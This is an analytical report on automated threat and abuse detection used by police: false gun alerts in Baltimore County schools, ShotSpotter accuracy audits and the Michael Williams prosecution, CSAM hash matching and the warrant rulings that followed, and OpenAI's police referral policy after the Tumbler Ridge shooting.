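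Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete because software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. For example, a dark object stands out less against dark skin in poor light. Comparing false alerts across schools or groups of students would test for this. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which no test of the software could answer.

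Councilman Julian Jones, who had demanded a review, said the two agencies had shown him cases in which Omnilert captured information that "helped prevent bad outcomes". The agencies did not describe those cases publicly. Those cases might justify the system, but without details the public cannot weigh them against the thousands of alerts that needed no police response.

On 7 November, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, Omnilert flagged another suspected gun at Parkville High School in the same county. Officers searched the building while staff kept students in a supervised area, and they found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. The principal told families that police had ordered the sweep "out of an abundance of caution" (Gwilliam, 2025, *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun shuts down another school*).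 The district kept the software but retrained administrators and its police partners that month and said it would adopt the Inspector General's recommendations.

### Suing the company as well as the police

The students filed *Allen v. Omnilert* on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. *Omnilert*, a case page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, lists the company, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials as defendants. The students want damages and an order stopping the schools and the county from using the software until they have proper procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has ruled on the allegations. Omnilert told the Banner that it was studying the complaint and regretted how frightened the students and their relatives had been.

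The case could show whether a vendor has to pay for a wrong alert, as Eberhart (2026) points out in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*. The claim against Omnilert is for negligence, so the students have to prove that the company's carelessness caused the armed response, but not that it was a state actor. Omnilert can reply that the district caught the error and that the principal's call was a separate mistake. The students can answer that a company that texts a picture of a suspected gun to fifteen people should expect one of them to call the police. The students seem to have the stronger argument on foreseeability, but a jury might still put most of the blame on the officials.

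The Kansas City Defender reports that Omnilert has a designation under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 statute that limits the liability of companies selling anti-terrorism technology. The designation may not protect Omnilert from claims over the Kenwood incident, because the statute concerns claims that arise from an act of terrorism and nobody committed one there.

Whether the police acted lawfully depends largely on what the resource officer knew. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court held that officers may briefly stop someone based on another department's bulletin if the issuer had reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause. By the same logic, the patrol officers can't rely on the precinct's report alone if the resource officer had no adequate basis for making it. The complaint alleges that the resource officer had a screenshot from the principal. The number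 of people detained also matters, because the officers detained four and the alert concerned an object in one person's hand.

### How a bang becomes a police dispatch

Street microphones give the police even less to look at than school cameras do. SoundThinking, a California company, sells ShotSpotter, the best-known acoustic gunshot detection system, and puts its sensors on rooftops and lampposts across a neighbourhood. *Gunshot Detection*, a guide from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains that such systems detect, record and locate the sound of gunfire, and that some of the microphones must listen all the time.

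A loud, sudden noise reaches the nearest sensor first. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if one sensor detects a bang half a second after another, the source is about 170 metres further from it. The points on the map that fit that difference form a curve. A third sensor produces a second curve, and the estimated location is where the two cross. Echoes from buildings can distort the timing, which is one reason the company prefers to have more than three sensors detect the noise.

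Software then estimates whether the noise was a gunshot, a firework or something else, such as a car backfiring. An employee in one of the company's review centres listens to the recording, studies the shape of the sound wave and can overrule the software. If the employee decides the noise was probably gunfire, the company sends police an alert with a location, usually within a minute of the noise. Dispatchers send officers, who search for casings, damage, witnesses or a victim.

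The company's employee therefore makes the last check by listening, before the alert goes to police. At Kenwood the reviewers had a picture, and the district's staff could see from it that there was no gun. A police dispatcher has no comparable way to overrule a ShotSpotter reviewer, so officers can't learn whether the alert was right until they reach the scene, and may not learn it even then.

### What two city audits found

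An August 2021 audit by Chicago's Office of Inspector General covered January 2020 to May 2021. Over those 17 months, the company sent police 50,176 alerts that it considered probable gunfire. Officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. The share rises to about 11 percent without the roughly 8,300 alerts for which police records gave no outcome. The auditors matched only 1,056 alerts directly to a documented stop of a person, but they also found that some officers cited an area's history of alerts as a reason for stopping someone there.

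New York City's Comptroller, its elected financial watchdog, found similar numbers in June 2024 after sampling months from 2022 and 2023. Police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts as shootings, depending on the month. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts, confirmed 122 (13 percent) and judged 47 to be unfounded. They could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. The company could still meet its contractual target of 90 percent accuracy, because unconfirmed alerts did not count against it. The police department defended the system and renewed the contract later that year.

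The dispute centers on those 771 alerts. Someone may have fired a gun even if the officer finds nothing. Most bullets that miss a person leave little trace in the dark, revolvers do not eject their casings, and someone who fires from a car may drop the casings inside it. The alert's location may be slightly off, or the shots may have come from a fenced yard. Witnesses may be afraid to talk. The economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac found in 2016 that only about 12 percent of gunfire incidents in two US cities led to an emergency call. Supporters often cite this to explain why so many alerts have no witness. But Carr and Doleac measured gunfire with ShotSpotter data, so if many of the alerts in that data were fireworks that nobody had reason to report, the true share is higher.

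SoundThinking replied to the Chicago audit that missing evidence does not make an alert wrong. It claims 97 percent accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent across its customers. Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy it hired, reviewed these figures, which depend largely on police departments reporting errors to the company. An officer who finds an empty street usually doesn't know whether the alert was wrong, so he reports no error. The company then counts the alert as correct, though a reader of the audits might count it as wrong.

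If nearly all of ShotSpotter's alerts in Chicago were correct, officers failed to document a gun crime after more than 45,000 real incidents of gunfire in 17 months, or close to 90 a day. That is a lot even for a city where about 4,000 people were shot in 2020, but it is not impossible. If only the documented cases were real, the system was wrong nine times in ten, which is hard to believe given how easily gunfire goes unrecorded. The share of correct alerts is probably well between these extremes, but neither the audits nor the company's figures show where.

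A city could narrow it with the kind of experiment Justice Kagan preferred for drug dogs. Police would safely fire guns at recorded times and places, set off fireworks at others, and not tell the company's reviewers which was which. This would give error rates for both kinds of noise. Precision on a particular street would still depend on how many fireworks people set off there.

### Whether the alerts help

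Even accurate alerts are worth paying for only if they change something. The criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues found that police in Kansas City, Missouri, collected more ballistic evidence where they had gunshot detection, but shootings did not fall. Chicago introduced gunshot detection district by district, and the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that police there were slower to respond to urgent 911 calls afterward. Dispatchers sent someone about a minute later on average, and officers took longer to arrive, apparently because alerts kept them busy.

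Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, switched the system off in September 2024, against the wishes of most of the city council. Supporters, including the police superintendent, argued that it had saved lives in shootings that nobody reported. WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* reports an analysis by the sociologist Rob Vargas, which found that homicides fell by about 32 percent between January and 22 September 2025 in the police beats that had lost their sensors. Fatal shootings across the city fell by almost the same proportion that year. It therefore looks unlikely that removing the microphones caused a sudden rise in killings, but these figures can't rule out a small loss of life, because violence was falling for other reasons.

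*UChicago study on faults of gunshot detection tool faces criticism* (The College Fix, July 2026) reported an objection that the University of Chicago study did not look at gunshots. Such a study can measure police work or crime, but not how often an alert is right.

Johnson has also blamed ShotSpotter for the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot in March 2021 while responding to an alert. Prosecutors said that a man with Toledo had just fired a gun, so the alert was apparently correct. A more accurate system would not have prevented his death, so the case is more relevant to how police approach armed suspects than to how well the system detects gunfire.

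Chicago has been looking for a replacement for ShotSpotter that covers the whole city and reports incidents within 60 seconds with 95 percent accuracy. If that means 95 percent of alerts must be gunfire, the city will need a way to determine whether alerts with no evidence were gunfire, or it will face the same dispute with the next vendor. Delays in the procurement department stalled the search in June 2026, ABC7 Chicago reported in *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls* (2026). By November the city was changing its plan to test the technology, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. Other cities also find it hard to leave ShotSpotter. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the microphones were still running in August after the contract had expired, while officials held new talks with the company (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026, *ShotSpotter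 may not shut down in New Bedford after all*).

### The murder charge against Michael Williams

On the night of 31 May 2020, during the unrest after the police murder of George Floyd, Michael Williams gave a lift to a neighbour in Chicago, 25-year-old Safarian Herring. Herring was shot during the ride, and Williams, who was in his sixties, told police that the bullet had come in through an open window. Nearly three months later they arrested him for murder, on the theory that he had shot Herring inside the car.

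According to Associated Press reporting in The Washington Times (2022), the prosecution's main evidence was security footage without sound, which showed a car crossing a junction, and a noise that ShotSpotter's sensors had detected. The ShotSpotter alert supplied evidence of a gunshot at the right time and place, which the video could not. Williams's later lawsuit alleged that police never established a motive, found a witness to the shooting or recovered a weapon (Burke and Tarm, 2022).

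But a gunshot at that time and place fitted Williams's account just as well, because the sensors could not tell whether the gun was inside the car or beside it. Chicago's contract with the company included a warning that officials should not, in most cases, rely on the system to detect shots inside vehicles or buildings. If the sensors often miss a shot inside a car and usually detect one in the street, then an alert makes it more likely that the shot was fired in the street. The alert used as evidence against Williams therefore slightly favoured his account over the prosecution's. Somebody in the city's government had presumably read the warning when the city bought the system, but detectives and prosecutors still built a case that ignored it.

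In July 2021 the technology site Motherboard reported, from court filings, that the software had first labelled the noise a firework and that a company reviewer had changed the label to gunfire about a minute later. It also reported that, months after the alert, an analyst changed the location from an address on South Lake Shore Drive to one about a mile away, near where the camera had filmed Williams's car. The company denied altering evidence and said the original alert and the later report had pointed to the same place. It sued Motherboard's publisher for defamation, and a Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2022.

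The change of label is the less worrying of the two, because overruling the software is the reviewer's job and this reviewer did it long before police suspected Williams. Still, a jury would have needed to know that the prosecution's gunshot was one employee's judgement, and that the software had classified the sound differently. A change of location months later would be far more serious, because by then an analyst could know which location helped the police.

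No judge resolved either point. Williams's public defender asked for a hearing on whether ShotSpotter's method was reliable enough to use in court, and prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence. In July 2021, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail, prosecutors said they did not have enough evidence to proceed, and the court dismissed the charge.

The company takes credit for his release. In a March 2026 statement, SoundThinking (2026) says that it contacted prosecutors once it learned of their theory and told them that ShotSpotter is not designed to detect gunfire in an enclosed vehicle. It adds that the defence had the same recordings and failed to raise the issue, that the system identifies gunfire and not individuals, and that the arrest report never mentioned ShotSpotter. These points shift much of the responsibility to the police and prosecutors, who drew a conclusion that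 the product could not support. But the company normally gets involved in a case only when prosecutors, defenders or courts ask, and it calls its approach to the prosecutors unprecedented. A defendant whose lawyer does not know the sensors' limits therefore cannot count on the company to disclose them.

Williams and others who objected to stops based on alerts sued the city in July 2022. Chicago agreed in August 2025 to pay $90,000 to two men who said officers had improperly stopped them after alerts. In March 2026, it became public that Williams would receive $500,000. He had accepted an offer of judgment, in which a defendant proposes a sum before trial to end the case. The city's law department noted that the judgment includes no finding that his claims were valid. SoundThinking was not a defendant, so the court did not have to consider whether the company should have told the detectives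 about the limits of its sensors before they arrested Williams.

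## Automated reports of child sexual abuse material

Congress has specified by law where companies must send reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whereas Baltimore County could choose who received a gun alert and who had to check it. A US technology company that learns of CSAM on its service must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that Congress established. NCMEC then makes the report available to the police.

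In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), no person looked at the reported files until a detective opened some of them. In 2020 Stephen Johnson saved more than two hundred abuse videos to his Google Drive account. Google scans such accounts voluntarily. The statute does not require companies to search for this material, but a company with "actual knowledge" of it must report it. Google's software matched Johnson's files to known abuse material and sent NCMEC 19 reports, with the files attached and a note that no employee had viewed them. NCMEC's computers did preliminary research and forwarded everything to a police task force, which passed it to the police in Washington, D.C. Detective Thomas Sullivan opened three or four of the videos that December.

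The matches were correct, and a jury convicted Johnson. Google's employees do open some flagged files before reporting them. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), they had viewed 31 of the 156 reported files.

### Known files and new ones

Google found Johnson's videos by hash matching, which recognises files that somebody has already identified. A hash is a short string of letters and digits that software calculates from a file. Identical files produce identical hashes, but nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash. When a trained reviewer at Google decides that an image shows abuse, the company stores its hash, and its computers compare new uploads with the stored hashes.

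Two different files almost never share an exact hash by chance. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has put the odds at one in 9.2 quintillion. NCMEC shares a list of 12.1 million hashes with technology companies, so on that figure the chance that an innocent file matches something on the list is

12.1 million ÷ 9.2 quintillion ≈ 1 in 760 billion.

A company that scanned a billion files a day would wait about two years for one such accident.

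That calculation does not cover looser matching. Offenders crop and compress files, which completely changes a file's exact hash, so companies also use methods that tolerate small changes. Google's video tool flags "slightly modified versions" of known videos, as well as known clips mixed with harmless footage. Its error rate is hard to establish from court records. In *Lowers*, the government's lawyer cited the quintillion figure, then conceded that no expert in the case had supplied it. The Fourth Circuit found no evidence on the accuracy of Google's own algorithm.

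Wrong labels are probably a bigger problem than chance matches. For example, a reviewer may mistake a young-looking adult for a child, and software will repeat that error for everyone who has a copy. In *United States v. Holmes* (2024), Facebook reported a match to material that did not meet the federal definition of child pornography. To guard against wrong labels, NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

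Hash matching cannot find a picture that nobody has catalogued, so it will miss new pictures of a child whose abuse began last week. To find new pictures, companies use classifiers, AI models that learn from labelled examples to estimate whether an image shows abuse. Their mistakes tend to affect people whose innocent photographs resemble the examples of abuse. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a billion new photographs show abuse. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags one in 100,000 innocent photographs would produce 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags would be correct. A company that uses a classifier therefore needs people to review the flags, and the reviewers need to know why somebody took the picture.

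### A father's photographs for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed swelling in his toddler's genital area. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times, who reported the case in August 2022, called him Mark. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics that cleared up the infection. Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google. The company's classifier flagged them, its reviewers did not overrule the flag, and two days later Google disabled his account. It also reported him to NCMEC, which alerted the police.

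A San Francisco investigator obtained warrants for everything in Mark's account, including his searches, location history, messages and photographs. He concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked, because Google provided both. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021.

Mark sent Google the police report, but the company refused to restore his account and stood by its decision when Hill asked. Claire Lilley, a child safety manager at Google, told her that the reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photographs. She said a later search of the account had also turned up a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought this was probably an innocent family moment. A father in Houston had a similar experience that month. Detectives cleared him after he showed them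 his messages with the paediatrician, but he did not get his account back either.

The police in both cities looked for corroboration before arresting anybody, unlike the officer in Reno who arrested Jason Killinger. Even so, they cleared Mark only after searching everything in his Google account. Google's refusal to restore the account is harder to defend. A company may ban legal pictures, and it cannot take every user's word that a photograph was for a doctor. But the investigator had seen the whole account and had no reason to favour Mark, so his conclusion was better evidence than a reviewer's impression of a few images.

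### Protection for companies that report

Mark considered suing Google but decided that it would cost too much. A claim over the report itself would also have faced section 2258B of the federal criminal code, which bars most civil claims and criminal charges against a company over its reports to the CyberTipline. The company loses this protection if it engages in intentional misconduct, acts with actual malice, recklessly disregards a substantial risk of physical injury, or reports for an unrelated purpose. Ordinary carelessness does not remove the protection, so the statute would bar a negligence claim over a CyberTip like the one the Baltimore students are bringing against Omnilert.

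A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to make a required report. The duty to report also covers "apparent" violations, which the Fourth Circuit reads as including debatable ones. ZwillGen, a law firm, concludes from *Lowers* that companies should report suspected material broadly, even where the exact age of the person depicted is not obvious.

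Congress had a good reason to grant this immunity. A company that feared a lawsuit after every mistake might stop scanning, since no law requires it to scan. Immunity also protects the employee who has to decide quickly whether a child is in danger. But the statute gives a company almost no financial reason to avoid a false report, and the police and the user bear most of the burden of one. Congress could keep immunity for honest mistakes and still require companies to reconsider an account ban once the police have cleared the user.

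### What reaches investigators

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total. About 2 million reports concerned the United States.

According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, up 69 percent from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. The number of users who broke the law did not necessarily rise by the same percentage. OpenAI says that it may send several reports about one user or file, and that the count includes follow-up reports on serious cases.

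NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI. Amazon sent 1.1 million of them after detecting suspected abuse material in data for training AI models, and none of those contained information that police could act on. Finding and removing such material is worthwhile, but a file that a company collected from the internet rarely leads to an offender. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

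Police have also complained about tips from Meta. In New Mexico's trial against the company, an investigator testified that the number of tips his department received from it had doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators*, which draws on The Guardian's reporting. Many lacked the images, videos or text he needed, and some described no crime. Officers called such tips "junk" and suspected that Meta's AI was flagging too much because the company wanted to avoid penalties.

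Their suspicion is plausible, but a change in the law could explain part of the increase. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child to commit a sexual offence. Reports of enticement rose by 158 percent in 2025. A short excerpt from a conversation may or may not look like enticement, depending on what came before it. Meta could help settle the matter by publishing how many of its tips came from software alone and how many of those were useful.

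Nobody publishes a precision figure for the CyberTipline as a whole. Germany's federal police found that nearly half of the roughly 205,000 reports they received from NCMEC in 2024 described nothing criminal under German law. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory gathered estimates that about 5 to 8 percent of US reports led to an arrest, and published them in 2024. Police may lack the staff to pursue a good report, so a low arrest rate does not mean that the other reports were false.

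A correct match can also lead the police to the wrong people, because an internet address identifies a connection, not the person using it. In *Lowers*, Google matched the files correctly and its report reached a sheriff's office in Bedford County, Virginia. About half a year passed before anyone discovered that the internet address belonged to a home in Chesapeake. Police there searched the house of a couple with children aged 8 and 13, took ten devices and found nothing. The couple's 21-year-old son, Nico Lowers, had moved to North Carolina, and officers later found hundreds of abuse images in his apartment.

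These costs have to be weighed against the reports' help in finding children. In 2025 NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports to police because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. More than 800 enticement reports involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material in 2024 and 2025, and many of the offenders were people in the children's lives who had direct access to them. Police might never have learned of some of these children without a company's report.

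Counts of possible victims should be read with care. NCMEC said it alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, and Hill found that this count included the sons of Mark and the Houston father. Turning off the scanning would still be a serious loss because its benefits are large. But the 53,000 urgent reports were only about one in 400, and unusable tips take up time that investigators could have spent on the urgent ones.

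Improving reports would help more than reducing their number. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals, recommends that people review what AI flags before a company reports it, that companies include enough of a conversation to show its meaning, and that they combine files about one user into one report. OpenAI itself could combine more files, since it reported 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026, or about one per report, although follow-up reports without any files could hide some combining. Companies could also say which images they believe are AI-generated, because an investigator who lacks that information may spend days looking for a child who does not exist. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies labelled about 11,000.

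### When a detective is the first to look

If a Google employee has opened a file, the private search doctrine usually lets the police open it without a warrant. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files like Johnson's, which only software had examined.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported four email attachments after an automated match, and an officer opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that the government had not shown that the private search doctrine covered the officer's search, because he learned what the pictures showed, while Google's computers had found only that the files matched earlier ones. The court vacated Luke Wilson's conviction.

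In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit reached the same conclusion about a single image in Ryan Maher's email account. The government argued that a Google reviewer had already seen the picture, since someone must have viewed the original before storing its hash. The court replied that the original was in a different file that did not belong to Maher. He could not have objected to a police search of that file, so searching it could not end his privacy in his own file. The Fourth Circuit adopted this reasoning in March 2026.

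The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) ruled for the police. They reasoned that an exact match makes it nearly certain that the officer will see only what the company's reviewer saw, which puts the officer in the same position as the agent who reopened the parcel in *Jacobsen*.

The argument in *Reddick* and *Miller* is fairly strong for an exact match to a file that several analysts have checked. But police open a reported file partly to find out whether the match and the label are right. To the extent that opening it is a real check, the officer learns something new, and the private search doctrine no longer fits. The argument is weakest for classifiers. When a classifier flags a new photograph that nobody at the company opens, no person has seen even a copy of it, so the reasoning in the two cases does not support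 the police.

State courts have also taken sides. In January 2026 Wisconsin's highest court ruled for the police in *State v. Gasper*, although nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed the video, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). Justice Rebecca Frank Dallet agreed that the evidence was admissible, but Courthouse News reports that she thought the investigator had gone further than Snapchat's search. In February the court held unanimously that Google's voluntary scanning is a private search, according to ACSOL's *WI* (2026). Whether scanning is voluntary matters outside Wisconsin too, because if the government required it, a court could treat the company as the government's agent and demand a warrant for the scan.

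In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit counted three federal appeals courts that require a warrant for a file that only software has matched, and two that do not. It declined to join either side. It reasoned that the earlier cases concerned exact matches, whereas Google's video tool might have flagged Johnson's files for a partial or modified match, and it knew of no court that had accepted an inexact one. *Gasper* may be close to an example, because NCMEC had matched the video in that case to "visually similar files".

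Judge Raymond Randolph, who agreed with the result in *Johnson*, would have decided the question for the police. Google had told its users that it might review their content and report illegal material, so in his view Johnson could not reasonably expect privacy in those files. He also compared the software to a drug dog, since both are trained to detect contraband. The Fourth Circuit had already answered both points. It reasoned that hotel guests know a housekeeper may come in but do not invite the police by accepting this, and that a dog's alert reveals only whether drugs are present, while a detective who opens a wrongly flagged file may see someone's private photographs.

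Requiring a warrant does not burden police heavily here, because the files are copies that a suspect cannot delete and the Second Circuit thought that a match might well establish probable cause. A federal appeals court went further in the case of a defendant named Johnsen, according to the excerpt in Devin's Digest (2026). It upheld a warrant that relied partly on hash matches, even though officers had not viewed the suspect files. The judges reasoned that requiring officers to look first would demand certainty, when the law requires only a fair probability. In Johnson's case, Sullivan eventually applied for a warrant on a prosecutor's advice, but the magistrate refused to sign it because he thought it unnecessary.

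So far the dispute has freed very few defendants. Maher, Lowers and Johnson all lost their appeals. In Maher's case the police had acted in good faith, in Lowers's the link between the unlawful search and the evidence was too remote, and in Johnson's Sullivan had reasonably relied on the magistrate. Officers in the circuits that now require a warrant will find it harder to claim good faith in future cases. A warrant offers limited protection to somebody like Mark, because the San Francisco police obtained warrants that gave them access to his whole account.

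The U.S. Supreme Court could resolve the disagreement. In April 2026, Michael Gasper asked it to hear his case, according to its docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026). In June, the Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police had conducted a search when they obtained a robbery suspect's location data from Google. Adam Blocker, who had lost in the Seventh Circuit in May, relies on *Chatrie* in Fidell, Hardwicke, Hughes and colleagues' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari, Blocker v. United States* (2026). He asks whether users who accept a company's terms of service thereby let the government search their files without a warrant.

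The answer may also matter for other crimes. Park (2025), in the *Columbia Law Review*, considers the effects of extending mandatory reporting to drug offences and urges courts to follow *Wilson* and *Maher* whenever software searches for crime. A hash match at least points to a picture that a person has examined, but a message about drugs or a threat of violence usually has no known original to match, and its meaning depends on what the sender intended and who reads it.

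## Chatbot companies that report users to the police

OpenAI tells the police when it believes that a ChatGPT user may be about to hurt somebody. It makes these reports, called referrals, on its own initiative. US law requires companies to report child abuse material that they know about, but OpenAI decides which violent conversations to report. In June 2025 it banned a teenager in British Columbia over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people. This is the best-known error by a chatbot company, and unlike most of the errors in earlier sections, it was a failure to report rather than a false alarm.

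### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), dated 28 April, describes how the company handles threats of violence. Automated tools search users' messages and behaviour for signs of harm. They include classifiers, hash matching, lists of blocked terms and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering). Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. Staff investigate a limited number of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria, and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

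The reviewers have a harder job than the staff at Kenwood High School, who had a picture to look at. Reviewers can see from a conversation that somebody wrote about a shooting, but they often can't tell whether the writer is planning one, drafting a thriller or describing a nightmare.

OpenAI calls its criteria for referral flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Suppose a student spends several weeks telling the chatbot that he hates his classmates, asking how long police take to reach a rural school and writing scenes in which a boy like him opens fire. He names no school and no date. If the company required evidence of a specific plan, it would probably ban him without calling the police. Under the flexible criteria, it can call them if his messages, taken together, look dangerous enough. The danger must still seem imminent, but without a date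 the reviewers have to infer that from his tone and how often he returns to the subject.

A user can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI's statement describes no appeal against a referral to the police, and the user may first learn of one when an officer visits. The officer may have no crime to investigate, since a violent fantasy typed to a chatbot does not threaten anybody who can read it. But the officer can talk to the user's family or school and ask whether the user has access to guns, and a newly bought rifle would corroborate the referral.

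### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

Jesse Van Rootselaar lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Giansante reports in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, a post for a Canadian internet law clinic, that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for reporting at the time.

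Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. Banning her without a referral may have had the drawbacks of both acting and doing nothing, since she learned from it that the company had noticed her conversations, while the police and her school remained unaware of them.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

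Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's staff to Ottawa two weeks later. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would make changes if the company did not do so very quickly, The Logic reported. In the letter that followed, O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds. She wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago" and would refer the banned account to police if it discovered the account today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town that spring for not alerting the police.

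Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed, and OpenAI did not answer. O'Leary's wording suggests that they changed after the ban but before the shooting. If so, the account met the new criteria for a referral for some time before the shooting, but OpenAI did not apply them to it. The company could review recent bans for violence whenever it loosens its criteria. That would take far less work than screening every old conversation, because staff have already identified those users.

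The claim that OpenAI would refer the account today is also hard to test, because people who know what happened will find the early signs more alarming than they looked at the time. A fair test would mix Van Rootselaar's messages with those of other banned users who harmed nobody, then ask reviewers who did not recognise the case which users they would report. If they picked her along with hundreds of others, the new criteria would lead OpenAI to report many more people who harmed nobody than O'Leary's letter suggests.

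### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

On 2 September 2026 teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI in federal court in California. They allege that the company knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims against the company and Altman. British Columbia's government later sued as well, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If the province can prove that, OpenAI will find it harder to present the decision as a close call on which its reviewers disagreed.

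In September, OpenAI argued that courts in British Columbia are better placed than those in California to hear the cases, because the witnesses and records are in the province and the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A US court can decline a case on this ground even when it has the power to hear it. Much of the evidence is in British Columbia, as OpenAI says, but the plaintiffs chose to sue the company where it has its headquarters. The province's own government is also suing in California, which makes it awkward for OpenAI to rely on British Columbia's interest in the matter.

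OpenAI has also moved to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to tell the police about Van Rootselaar. It filed the motion weeks before an unredacted version appeared on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

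That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) considers whether courts should extend it to AI companies. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told clinicians there that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They asked the campus police to confine him. The officers thought he seemed rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her, and her parents sued because nobody had warned the family.

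A person normally has no legal duty to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. California's highest court made an exception for therapists. Once a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that victim. Under the state's current statute, a therapist can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty of this kind, 17 that allow a therapist to warn but do not require it, and four that recognise neither.

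OpenAI's point about an identifiable victim is strong if Van Rootselaar never named her targets. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a teenager who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he did. California's highest court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had threatened a class of children rather than a particular child. A threat against one small school might fall between *Thompson* and *Tarasoff*. The court would have to decide whether the school's occupants, a few hundred at most, are identifiable enough.

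The company's comparison with therapists is weaker. OpenAI's reviewers never met Van Rootselaar and had no training relationship with her or power to confine her. But they had read her messages, banned her and discussed calling the police, so they knew unusually much about the danger. California's courts have also imposed special duties on others besides therapists. In 2018 the state's highest court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom. Lior adds that a duty to warn conflicts less with an AI company's role than with a therapist's, because users have weaker legal rights to confidentiality than patients.

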